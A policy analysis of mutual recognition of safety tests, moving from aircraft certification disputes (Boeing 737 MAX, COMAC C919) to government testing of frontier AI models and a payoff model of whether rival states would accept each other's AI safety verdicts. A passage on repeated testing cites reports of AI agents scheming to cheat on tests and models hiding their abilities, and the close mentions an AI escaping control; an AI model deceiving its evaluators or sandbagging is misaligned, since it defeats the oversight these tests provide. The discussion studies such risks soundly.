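Safety reasonably explains the first of these delays. The CAAC had good reason to check the FAA's work, and a later review could use other countries' experience with the modified aircraft. Safety explains the years after December 2021 less well, because the CAAC had by then accepted the design changes. The pandemic explains some of the remaining delay, since China kept strict travel controls until the end of 2022 and its airlines had little need for more aircraft. MAX flights resumed within weeks of the country's reopening.

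Deliveries took another year, which the pandemic does not explain. Relations with the United States were poor for much of this period, and deliveries resumed about two months after the two presidents met in San Francisco. The timing suggests a political motive but does not prove one, because airlines and regulators also had to check aircraft that had been in storage for years.

Chinese airlines stopped accepting Boeing aircraft in April 2025, when China and the United States imposed very high tariffs on each other's goods, and began accepting them again after a truce. There had been no new safety finding about the aircraft. Trade policy can therefore interrupt sales even when the regulator has approved the aircraft, which makes recognition by a rival state less valuable to an exporter than recognition by a friendly one.

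Trade also gave China a reason to let the MAX return. Its airlines had already bought many of the aircraft and wanted to fly them, and COMAC could not supply nearly enough jets to replace Boeing's. COMAC had delivered only 37 C919s to Chinese airlines by July 2026, three years after the model entered service. China could delay deliveries to put pressure on the United States, but its airlines could not keep growing for long without Boeing.

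### Europe's validation of the C919

The C919 is a single-aisle airliner that China hopes will compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. The CAAC certified it in 2022. EASA is now validating it under an aviation safety agreement that the EU and China signed in 2019. In 2025 EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said the work would take another three to six years.

EASA's pilots began flying the C919 in Shanghai in January 2026. By July they had almost finished and had found "no major hardware risks", according to two sources quoted in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). The pilots put the aircraft into stalls and spins to test its structure and compare the results with European requirements. Flight tests are part of the third of four steps in the certification process, and the sources cautioned that a certificate was not imminent.

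Regulators also want to know how well the C919 lasts in service. The first C919s to reach heavy maintenance checks, in 2026, should provide useful data, according to *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026). An authority needs less of this data from an established manufacturer, because it can judge a new model partly by the record of earlier ones.

EASA can validate a Chinese aircraft without having as much confidence in the CAAC as it has in the FAA, because it can test the aircraft itself. It has done much more of its own testing on COMAC's aircraft than an importing authority would normally do for a Gulfstream jet. This takes years and requires COMAC to give foreign pilots and engineers extensive access to its aircraft, which COMAC accepts because it wants the certificate.

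Europe has commercial reasons both to delay and to speed up its approval of the C919. A European certificate could help the C919 take sales from Airbus, but Airbus also sells many aircraft in China and would suffer if China retaliated. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (June 2026) reported a claim that China had already delayed Airbus deliveries because Europe was slow to approve the C919. If the claim is true, China has used Airbus as leverage, much as Trump used Bombardier. But EASA has not responded as quickly as Canada did.

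By late November the C919 still had no European certificate, and *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) described Western approval as taking many years. EASA probably has stronger safety reasons to take its time than Canada had with Gulfstream. Canada was considering jets that the FAA and EASA had already approved, from a manufacturer with a long record. The C919 is a new airliner from a company with little experience exporting jets, and no major Western authority has certified it.

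A European certificate could help COMAC even if no European airline bought the C919. Chen (2026) reported in *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* that an executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent company thought Western approval would give the aircraft more opportunities. An airline in another country may want EASA's judgement because it trusts the CAAC's less, or because its own regulator could not easily do a full review.

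COMAC has found customers who do not insist on Western approval. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have put nine C909s into service, carrying more than 700,000 passengers, and that Air Cambodia agreed in July 2026 to buy 20. The C919 has begun to fly abroad, but only with Chinese airlines. Air China, for example, flies it to Ulaanbaatar under a Chinese certificate, which Mongolia must recognise under Article 33. Selling the C919 to foreign airlines is harder. COMAC displayed it at the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, but Gulf airlines continued to place their large orders with Airbus and Boeing.

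## Who would save if countries accepted each other's tests of AI models

An aircraft maker needs approval from every country where it wants to sell. A frontier AI developer can release a new model online in most countries without waiting for any government to test it. Friendly governments sometimes test the same model, but usually because the developer lets them. Mutual recognition would save a developer only the tests it would otherwise have to repeat, and in late 2026 there are few of these.

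### Which governments test frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests new models before release if developers agree to share them. By March 2025 it had evaluated 16 models, as Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues reported in *Looking Ahead* (2025), a policy brief on how the institute and the EU's AI Office could work together. It had also run joint tests with the United States, Japan and Singapore. The institute enforces no rules, so a developer that refuses a test can still release its model in Britain.

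American developers also give models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing body, before release, and this too is voluntary. A presidential order of June 2026 relied on voluntary clearance (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Some states have their own frontier AI laws. California's is already in force and carries penalties, but it mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, so it does not add another government test.

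The EU has much stronger powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The office may do so if a developer's documents leave doubt about whether the developer has followed the rules, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

In July 2026 the Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal what the testers did.

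Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July regulation also lets it keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can use these powers when something seems wrong, but the Act does not require it to test every model before release.

According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also let several independent evaluators use the model free of charge, and must not release a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Since the developer sets the criteria and decides whether the risks are acceptable, its judgement is closer to a supplier's declaration than to a government certificate.

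| Government | Tester | Can a developer refuse? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Yes | Not through the institute |
| United States | CAISI | Yes | Not through CAISI, but it has restricted access from abroad |
| European Union | AI Office or experts it appoints | No, if the Commission demands access | Yes, within the EU |

Few other countries could repeat these tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with British and other foreign contributors, compared public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in their laws and institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking whether developers comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy their models.

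### What Article 39 covers

The AI Act already provides for mutual recognition, though for a different group of products. Article 39 lets a testing body outside the EU do the work of an EU notified body if its home country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard.

Suppose a company in Toronto makes software that infers people's emotions from their faces. The EU's AI Act generally treats such software as high-risk. If the EU and Canada had an agreement covering AI, a Canadian laboratory could assess the software against the EU's rules and certify it, as under an ordinary mutual recognition agreement.

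Recital 127, in the introductory text of the EU's AI Act, explicitly gives trade as a reason for mutual recognition. It cites the EU's World Trade Organization commitments on technical barriers to trade and calls on the Commission to "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries".

An agreement to accept each other's tests would not save much yet. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that Europe's standards bodies had missed their 2025 target for the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance, so a Canadian laboratory would have no settled European standard to test against. The EU AI Act also lets the makers of many high-risk systems assess those systems themselves, so an agreement would not save them a certifier's fee.

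Article 39 does not apply to frontier models as such, because it belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which only the Commission enforces, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. A foreign laboratory might one day certify a recruitment tool built on a frontier model, but not the model itself.

An agreement under Article 39 also could not let a foreign laboratory grant permission to train a model, because developers do not need permission from any European body to begin training. The Commission can, however, remove a dangerous model from the European market.

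### What a repeated test costs

Little has been published on what it costs to test a single frontier model. Governments pay their own testers, so the developer's costs are mainly secure access to the model, the staff who help the testers, and any delay to the release.

A hypothetical developer has spent $1 billion training a model and expects to earn $40 million a week from customers in a second country. That country requires its own test, which takes three weeks and $2 million of the developer's staff time. If the test starts only after the home test ends, the developer loses up to $120 million in sales, bringing the total cost to as much as 12% of what it spent on training. If the two governments test at the same time, the cost is $2 million, or 0.2%.

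As with telecoms equipment, the delay matters far more than the test. It may matter even more for AI, because developers replace their models so quickly that they may never recover the lost weeks. But a developer doesn't need an MRA to avoid most of this delay. It can give both governments the model on the same day, as Gulfstream in effect did when the American and European authorities approved the G800 together. The governments could also set a time limit for testing. Under an OpenAI plan that Khan examines, a developer could release its model if CAISI had not finished testing by a deadline.

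Even the $120 million is hypothetical today, because neither the British institute nor CAISI can make a developer wait, and the AI Office does not routinely test models before release.

Two governments that shared the work of testing would avoid only a few tests, since Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, whereas the FDA has thousands of drug factories to monitor. But each test needs people who understand the newest models, and governments struggle to find them. In March 2025 the EU's AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. Such an office could gain a lot from British results, and it could use them without promising Britain anything in return.

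### What developers are asking for

Frontier developers would be likely supporters of a mutual recognition agreement for AI, since they sell the same model in many countries. However, their main proposals in 2026 were about American rules.

On 2 June, OpenAI published its plan for a federal law. Congress would take the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, apply them nationally and stop states from regulating the same risks. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor each year.

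Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In one respect this is closer to a type certificate than OpenAI's plan is, because the government's decision would have legal force. It would also give other countries something more definite to recognise, since a British regulator can't accept an American approval if the tester only writes a report.

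Both companies would face fewer conflicting demands under a single set of strong federal rules. OpenAI's plan would achieve this through harmonisation, with federal rules replacing state laws. Under mutual recognition, California would keep its own rules and accept New York's tests. Developers can hope for the simpler solution of a single set of rules within the US because Congress can override state laws, but it has no such power over EU law.

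OpenAI cites American companies' support for the EU code and their work with the British institute as foundations for a federal law. Khan objects that the EU code, the state laws and CAISI's work do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer could pass one government's test without answering another's questions, so governments would have to agree on many common standards before recognizing each other's tests.

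Developers have also shown more interest in the standards than in the tests when lobbying in Europe. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September 2026 that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and prevent a race to the bottom. If all governments adopted the same industry-led standards, developers would save on adapting to different rules as well as on repeating tests. Trade economists likewise found that standards matter more than tests for ordinary goods.

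Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so OpenAI would not get the single rule it wants. Their main provisions cover American evaluators and the US government's powers, and do not include recognition of foreign test results.

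If one of these bills became law, duplication could become a burden, because a developer might face a compulsory test in the United States and a demand from the European Union for access to the same model. The electrical manufacturers who ignored OSHA's annex had no foreign test to avoid, and AI developers are in much the same position now, though a binding test abroad could change that.

### Why Washington held models back from British testers

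The clearest dispute over repeated testing came from the exporting state, the United States. It had agreed with Britain in 2024 to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and consider exchanging staff, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. But in early September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the British institute its latest model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

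News emerged on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

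Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to give more partners access. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The White House soon reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the British before release, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the same the next day. The administration did not immediately comment. Two days earlier its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a wider change in policy.

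Market access explains little of this. The institute could not keep Anthropic's models out of Britain, so the company would not have lost sales by refusing the test. The White House wanted American testers to go first because a model that is good at finding security flaws could expose American systems. It did not complain that the British test was redundant or slow.

The British wanted to keep their test, partly because the institute looks for dangerous capabilities as well as product faults. If a new model can help hackers break into hospitals, the British government wants to know before they try, whether or not British companies buy the model. It could not learn what to defend against from an American certificate, but it might from a full American report, just as the FDA learns more from a European inspection report than from a certificate.

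The United States had already shown that it could keep models from foreign buyers altogether. In June it restricted the use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign governments, companies and individuals, and the EU responded by calling for cooperation on frontier AI, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* treats the measures as export controls and reports that they led allies to discuss a future without assured access to the best models.

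An MRA would not have helped Anthropic's European customers in June, because the obstacle was in Washington and no test in Brussels or London could have removed it. An MRA limits what the importing state can demand before it admits a product, but does not oblige the exporting state to allow its export.

### What governments promised in autumn 2026

While Washington was restricting British testing, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing before release and for outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The President of Finland published their joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September.

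The signatories also want governments to coordinate common standards and every region to have access to evaluations it can trust. They suggest that UN members consider a new body to set standards and check compliance. These steps could make recognition easier, but the signatories do not ask states to accept each other's results. Compulsory testing in 21 countries would create much of the duplication that an MRA is meant to remove. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the signatories did not include the governments of the main frontier developers.

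Britain, France and Japan joined a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, agree to publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and plan a public collection of testing tools and results (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

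Sierra Leone could use other countries' test results even if it had no laboratory of its own and gave nothing in return. A country like that would benefit by getting results from a test it could not have run itself, rather than by saving on a repeat test.

The declaration refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government may therefore adopt a standard that someone else has written, but the declaration does not commit Japan, for example, to accept a French test. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to be able to shut down models under their control. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth.

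Britain and Canada came a little closer to recognition in October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that they would work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Those practices could include how a company protects a model from theft. On tests, the two countries agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations, alongside staff exchanges and regular discussions of testing methods.

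### Proposals for recognising AI tests

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest how a fuller arrangement between Britain and the EU might work. The British institute and the AI Office would develop consistent ways of accrediting those who design evaluations, decide which of them should evaluate which systems, and recognise each other's results. They would also align how they measure risk, but each could still set its own limit on how much to accept. For example, if Britain found that a model gave real help to someone planning a cyberattack, the EU could accept that finding but reach a different decision about what the developer should do.

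The drug agreements divide the work in much the same way. Such a division is also easier to negotiate than recognition of approvals, especially since the AI Office is a regulator and the British institute is not. But Thurnherr and colleagues would keep the two bodies' work separate for some of the most important tests, those that need sensitive information or unusually deep access to a model. Where testing methods are uncertain, they suggest that both bodies interpret the results independently, so that the bodies can learn from any disagreement.

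*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Canadian research centre, makes a wider proposal to connect different countries' AI rules through certification, so that a firm would not need to start again in every market. Under its plan, governments would spend 18 months laying the foundations, then build up verification systems, and leave cross-border integration until the third to fifth year. The report cites collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and over 1,400 AI-related standards. Many of these do not concern frontier models, but they suggest that firms' main problem is the number of different rules.

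One objection to all such plans is that there is little duplication to remove. Developers can already refuse the British and American tests, and the EU seldom needs to repeat one. A government that negotiated a mutual recognition agreement now would use the time of its few experts to evaluate its partner, as the FDA did in the 1990s, and would gain very little.

Compulsory tests may be coming, and governments could agree on methods more cheaply before each has built its own system. Suppose five developers each release three major models a year. If all 21 countries behind the September call tested every model, they would carry out 315 tests a year. If one country tested each model and the others accepted its results, they would need only 15. But most of those countries lack the staff to test all 15 models themselves, so they would probably rely on someone else's results even without an agreement.

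Some repeated testing is also worth paying for. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks each frontier company to bring in several independent evaluators and let them say where they disagree. That month, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) pointed to reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests. If a model can hide its abilities, a second tester using a different method may catch what the first missed.

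Suppose 5% of new models have a serious hidden danger and a test misses it one time in five. With one test, 1% of models pass despite the danger. Adding a second test that is equally good and fully independent reduces this to 0.2%. In the OECD's terms, accepting the foreign result and skipping the second test would raise the risk of a wrong approval by 0.8 percentage points. In the earlier example, the repeated test cost up to $122 million if the developer had to wait for it, so it would be worth having if a missed danger would cause more than about $15 billion in damage. If the tests ran at the same time, the threshold would fall to $250 million.

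Repeating a test adds less if both testers use the same methods, because both may be misled in the same way. A common testing framework could therefore make it easier for countries to recognise each other's results but make repeat tests less informative. Governments could limit this problem by agreeing on how to report results while keeping some of their tests different and secret.

Reciprocity would be difficult even among allies. Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so an agreement with Norway or Australia would make access easier for American exporters but offer little to Norwegian or Australian ones. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but these companies sell far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States would have to offer its partners something else, such as early access to models or full test reports. Developers already give the British institute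 early access without a mutual recognition agreement, so long as the White House doesn't object.

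## What a rival would gain by accepting another state's permission to develop frontier AI

If the United States and Norway recognised each other's AI tests, American developers could sell their models to Norwegians a little more easily. The United States and China have much less to offer each other. The United States would gain little, for example, from a treaty that obliged it to accept a Beijing regulator's decision to let a Chinese developer train a model more powerful than any in use today.

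If the United States refused to recognize China's approval of a training run, the training could go ahead anyway. A country can keep a foreign aircraft out of its market by rejecting the type certificate, but if the United States rejected China's approval, it would only be accusing China of breaking the treaty. To stop the training, the American government would have to persuade China, impose sanctions, or threaten to restart training that American developers had paused.

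If the United States accepted a rival's permission to develop a frontier model, it might get no product to use, unlike when it accepts a foreign approval of an aircraft or a medicine. The model might never leave the developer's data centres, where researchers could use it to design its successor or to look for weaknesses in American computer systems. Both uses are possible even if the model is safe in the sense that its developer fully controls it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which they see as vital to their security. A government that agrees with them will see a rival's permission to train as a loss, even if the project is safe.

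### How far the two markets are closed

China and the United States could bargain over aircraft certificates because Boeing and COMAC each wanted the other country's approval. The leading AI developers have much less trade of this kind to protect. OpenAI cut off developers in China from its models in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. China has required a security assessment since 2023 for generative AI services that could influence public opinion.

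Chinese models reach Americans more easily. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so an American company can download and run them without either government's permission. Several US agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025, but those bans did not apply to private companies.

Recognising each other's safety tests would therefore give developers little new market access. A Chinese developer can already publish its weights without an American test. An American developer that wanted to enter China would have to reverse its own policy and then pass an assessment that covers political content, which no American tester is likely to certify.

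The two governments also have little reason to regard each other's testers as neutral. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing body, reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and were easier to trick into following malicious instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Some open-source developers dismissed the report as a political attack. The technical findings may well have been right, but when a government uses a safety test to promote its own industry, it is harder for a rival to accept that government's later tests.

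Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, an earlier World Internet Conference report, complain that export controls and "technological blockades" reflect zero-sum thinking and leave less room for cooperation. Closed markets alone do not rule out a treaty, but the gain from one would have to come from something other than sales, unless one side offered the other chips or trade in return.

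### A simple model of the choice

The figures in the model below are invented for illustration. Two rival states, A and B, have agreed to stop dangerous training and now have to decide who judges each project. They could test projects jointly, or each could accept the other's verdict.

Accepting B's verdict has three effects on A:

- A saves c, the cost of sending inspectors to B's project.
- When A's own developer wants to train a model, A avoids s, the damage from exposing its secrets to B's inspectors.
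- A faces an added chance, q, that B passes a dangerous project that joint testing would have stopped. A would then expect to lose L through accidents or misuse and D through the lead that B gains.

A should accept B's verdict if

c + s > q × (L + D)

D includes only the lead from projects that should not have passed, because B would gain the same lead from a safe project under joint testing.

Suppose c is $0.05 billion, s is $2 billion and L + D is $100 billion. By accepting, A saves $2.05 billion but risks losing $100 billion, so accepting is worthwhile only if q is below 2.05%. Almost all of the saving comes from secrecy, as the table shows.

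| Case | c | s | L + D | Acceptance pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.05 | 2 | 100 | 2.05% |
| Inspectors see fewer secrets | 0.05 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.25% |
| Inspectors see no secrets | 0.05 | 0 | 100 | 0.05% |
| The possible harm is ten times as great | 0.05 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.205% |

If no secrets were at stake, accepting B's verdict would save A $50 million on inspectors. For that saving to justify the risk, A would have to believe that B would wrongly pass at most one extra project in 2,000. A treaty on frontier AI might cover only a handful of projects a year, so these savings would not add up as they do for drug regulators.

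Whether q is low enough depends largely on B's honesty. In the earlier example, where 5% of models were dangerous, skipping the second test added 0.8 percentage points to the risk of a wrong approval. If B's regulator were honest and joint testing worked as well as two independent tests, q would equal that 0.8%, and A should accept B's verdict. If political pressure led the regulator to pass half of the dangerous models, q would rise to 2.3%, and A should insist on joint testing.

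A state might distrust a rival's safety approvals for the same reason that it wants to hide its secrets from the rival's inspectors. Allies expect little harm from what each other's inspectors learn, and they don't expect each other to lie. Between rivals, both risks are large. A state that has the most to gain from keeping inspectors out therefore also has the most to fear from relying on the other side's verdict.

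The model leaves out one attraction of recognition. A's regulator could approve A's own doubtful projects without B's inspectors objecting. A might welcome that freedom, but B would have it too, and each state should expect the other to use it.

### Why mutual restraint is not a reason to prefer recognition

A and B would sign the treaty mainly because each wants the other to stop dangerous projects. Let R be the value of that restraint to A. Under joint testing, A gets

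R − c − s

If it accepts B's verdicts, A gets

R − q × (L + D)

R appears in both lines, so restraint doesn't affect which arrangement is better for A, even when it accounts for most of the total. If R is 10, for example, joint testing leaves A with 7.95, while recognition leaves it with 7.7 if q is 2.3%, or 9.2 if q is 0.8%.

An AI treaty could stop dangerous projects even if its members did not recognize each other's safety decisions. A trade agreement has no comparable benefit separate from recognition, so a country that gives up recognition also gives up most of what the agreement was for.

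Recognition could save a treaty if A would not tolerate joint testing. Suppose R is only 1.5. Joint testing would leave A 0.55 worse off than no treaty, because A would lose more by exposing its secrets than it would gain from the restraint. Recognition would still leave A better off than no treaty if q were below 1.5%. This is the best case for recognition in the model, and it depends on states caring more about their secrets than about stopping each other's dangerous projects.

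### What arms control shows about secrecy

States have often faced a similar choice over weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when an agreement to arm less would leave both sides better off. They argue that inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage, and that states keep arming when no inspection can meet both conditions. Coe and Vaynman also treat the cost of inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of arming, which supports a small c in the model.

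In their terms, accepting a rival's verdict would be a "closed" deal, in which the state under the limit admits no inspectors and the other side relies on spies and satellites. Such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, G is the value of success compared with being caught, and k is the programme's cost. The left side represents what a cheating state stands to lose. S is the total gain from the deal, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. δ reduces the value of later gains and losses. If τ is too low, a cheating state risks too little and the deal fails.

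States could check compliance with the naval treaties between the world wars because battleships were huge, took years to build, and stood in open shipyards where spies could count them. The same powers failed to limit air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, and only inspectors could hope to tell which it was meant to build. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to curb a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

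Frontier AI has more in common with the aircraft factories than with the battleships. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what a model inside it can do or whether a regulator ignored bad test results. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder than warships to limit without inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on deceiving the other side. A government willing to do that could also pressure its own regulator, which would cost far less.

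In Coe and Vaynman's cases, governments worried that inspections would reveal too much and weaken their security. Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

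But no government in these cases responded by accepting its rival's word. They limited weapons they could observe for themselves, such as battleships, or found a less revealing form of inspection, or reached no agreement. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded where an earlier attempt to freeze missile numbers had failed, partly because satellites had improved. Secrecy is therefore a much better explanation for why states avoid inspections than for why they would trust each other's verdicts.

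Governments can instead reduce s, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. In the model, a comparable device for AI that cut s from 2 to 0.2 would make joint testing the better choice unless q were below 0.25%.

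In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss three ways to check AI commitments, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing. Until these methods work, joint testing may remain blocked.

A third party could also inspect both states and report only whether each had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the problem in principle, provided both states trust the inspector. Companies have begun to try something similar domestically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the American research organisation METR, roughly the access an employee has. China would have little reason to trust an American organisation to inspect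 on its behalf, or to let one into a Chinese laboratory.

Keeping inspectors out can also make a state look as if it is hiding something, as Iraq's experience suggests. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections in the 1990s mainly because he feared the United States would use them to help overthrow him. American officials took his refusal as a sign that he had weapons to hide. If B refused joint testing to protect its trade secrets, A could easily draw the same conclusion and raise its estimate of q.

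Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that governments worried about secrets in all of these negotiations. Their evidence that secrecy mattered more than other obstacles, such as domestic politics, is weaker, because they judge how serious that worry was partly from what officials said during the same talks.

### Why both sides may not value secrecy equally

Recognition lets both states keep their secrets, but A gives up what its inspectors would learn about B under joint testing. If that knowledge were worth 1.5 to A, it would offset all but 0.5 of A's secrecy loss from joint testing, and acceptance would be worthwhile only if q were below 0.55%.

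The state that leads in AI has more secrets to lose and less to learn, so it should prefer recognition more strongly than its rival does. A state that plans more projects than its rival also has more reason to accept recognition. Suppose A plans four projects and B plans two, with the starting figures otherwise unchanged. A would avoid four exposures and rely on B's verdict twice, so it could accept any q below 4.05%. B would avoid only two exposures and rely on A's verdict four times, so its limit would be 1.05%. Both states would have to agree to the treaty, and B would have good reason to demand joint testing.

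Secrecy is a shared benefit when exposure would hurt one side more than it helped the other. Inspectors might, for example, carry a method for making dangerous models back to a laboratory from which criminals or a third state could steal it, which would leave both A and B worse off. Two states that feared this might agree to limit what inspectors could take away without accepting each other's verdicts.

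### Relative gains and technology races

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often reject agreements that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. He expressed the idea in a formula, which with slightly different letters is

U = V − r(W − V)

An agreement is worth V − r(W − V) to a state, where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and r is how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose an agreement gives A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 3. If A is an ally that hardly minds the gap, with r at 0.1, the agreement is worth 0.8 to it. If A is a rival with r at 0.6, the agreement is worth −0.2, so A refuses it even though it would have made A better off.

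Trade negotiators can often rebalance an unequal deal by adding products, as the EU tried to do in 1998 by linking medicines to telecoms. States that recognise each other's AI verdicts have no obvious equivalent. If B approves more projects than A does, A can match it only by approving more of its own, which would defeat the purpose of the treaty. In the payoff model, D stands for the concern about falling behind. Removing D would raise the limit on q, though perhaps only modestly, because L is probably larger than D for a dangerous project. If L were 80 and D were 20, the limit would rise from 2.05% to about 2.6%.

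Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter most when only two states are involved. When there are more, a state that loses ground to one partner may make up for it by gaining on another. By this argument, relative gains should worry states less in trade than in frontier AI. Canada can sell to many countries if it falls behind the United States, but the United States and China are far ahead of most other countries in frontier AI and mainly compare themselves with each other.

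In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The danger grows the more the teams dislike seeing a competitor win. It also grows when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a stronger reason to take risks.

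Recognition may therefore have an advantage whichever state is ahead. If inspectors discovered that the two states were almost level, both governments could become more eager to race. However, the model has no inspectors who can stop a team from cutting back on safety, whereas joint testing would give both states that power. The effect on racing is more worrying if the treaty might collapse, because each state would then know exactly how close its rival was.

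Race theory also suggests that q would be highest in a close race, when B has the strongest incentive to pass a doubtful project and A has the most to lose if it does. Aircraft regulators face commercial pressure too, as the Gulfstream dispute showed, but approving a business jet slightly too early does not give Canada or the United States a lasting advantage over the other.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes the political economist Thomas Schelling's observation that two adversaries can both want an agreement and still fail to reach one because each holds out for better terms. Even if recognition benefited both states, they could disagree for years about whose safety rules the verdicts should follow or how many projects each could approve.

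### Whether shared fear of catastrophe is enough

The strongest case for recognition is based on shared danger rather than trade. If a dangerous AI system escaped control, it could harm every country, including the one that had approved it. B would then have good reason to test its own projects honestly, and A could rely on B's wish to survive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate, as they did in nuclear arms control. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise write that no country can remain unaffected by AI's risks.

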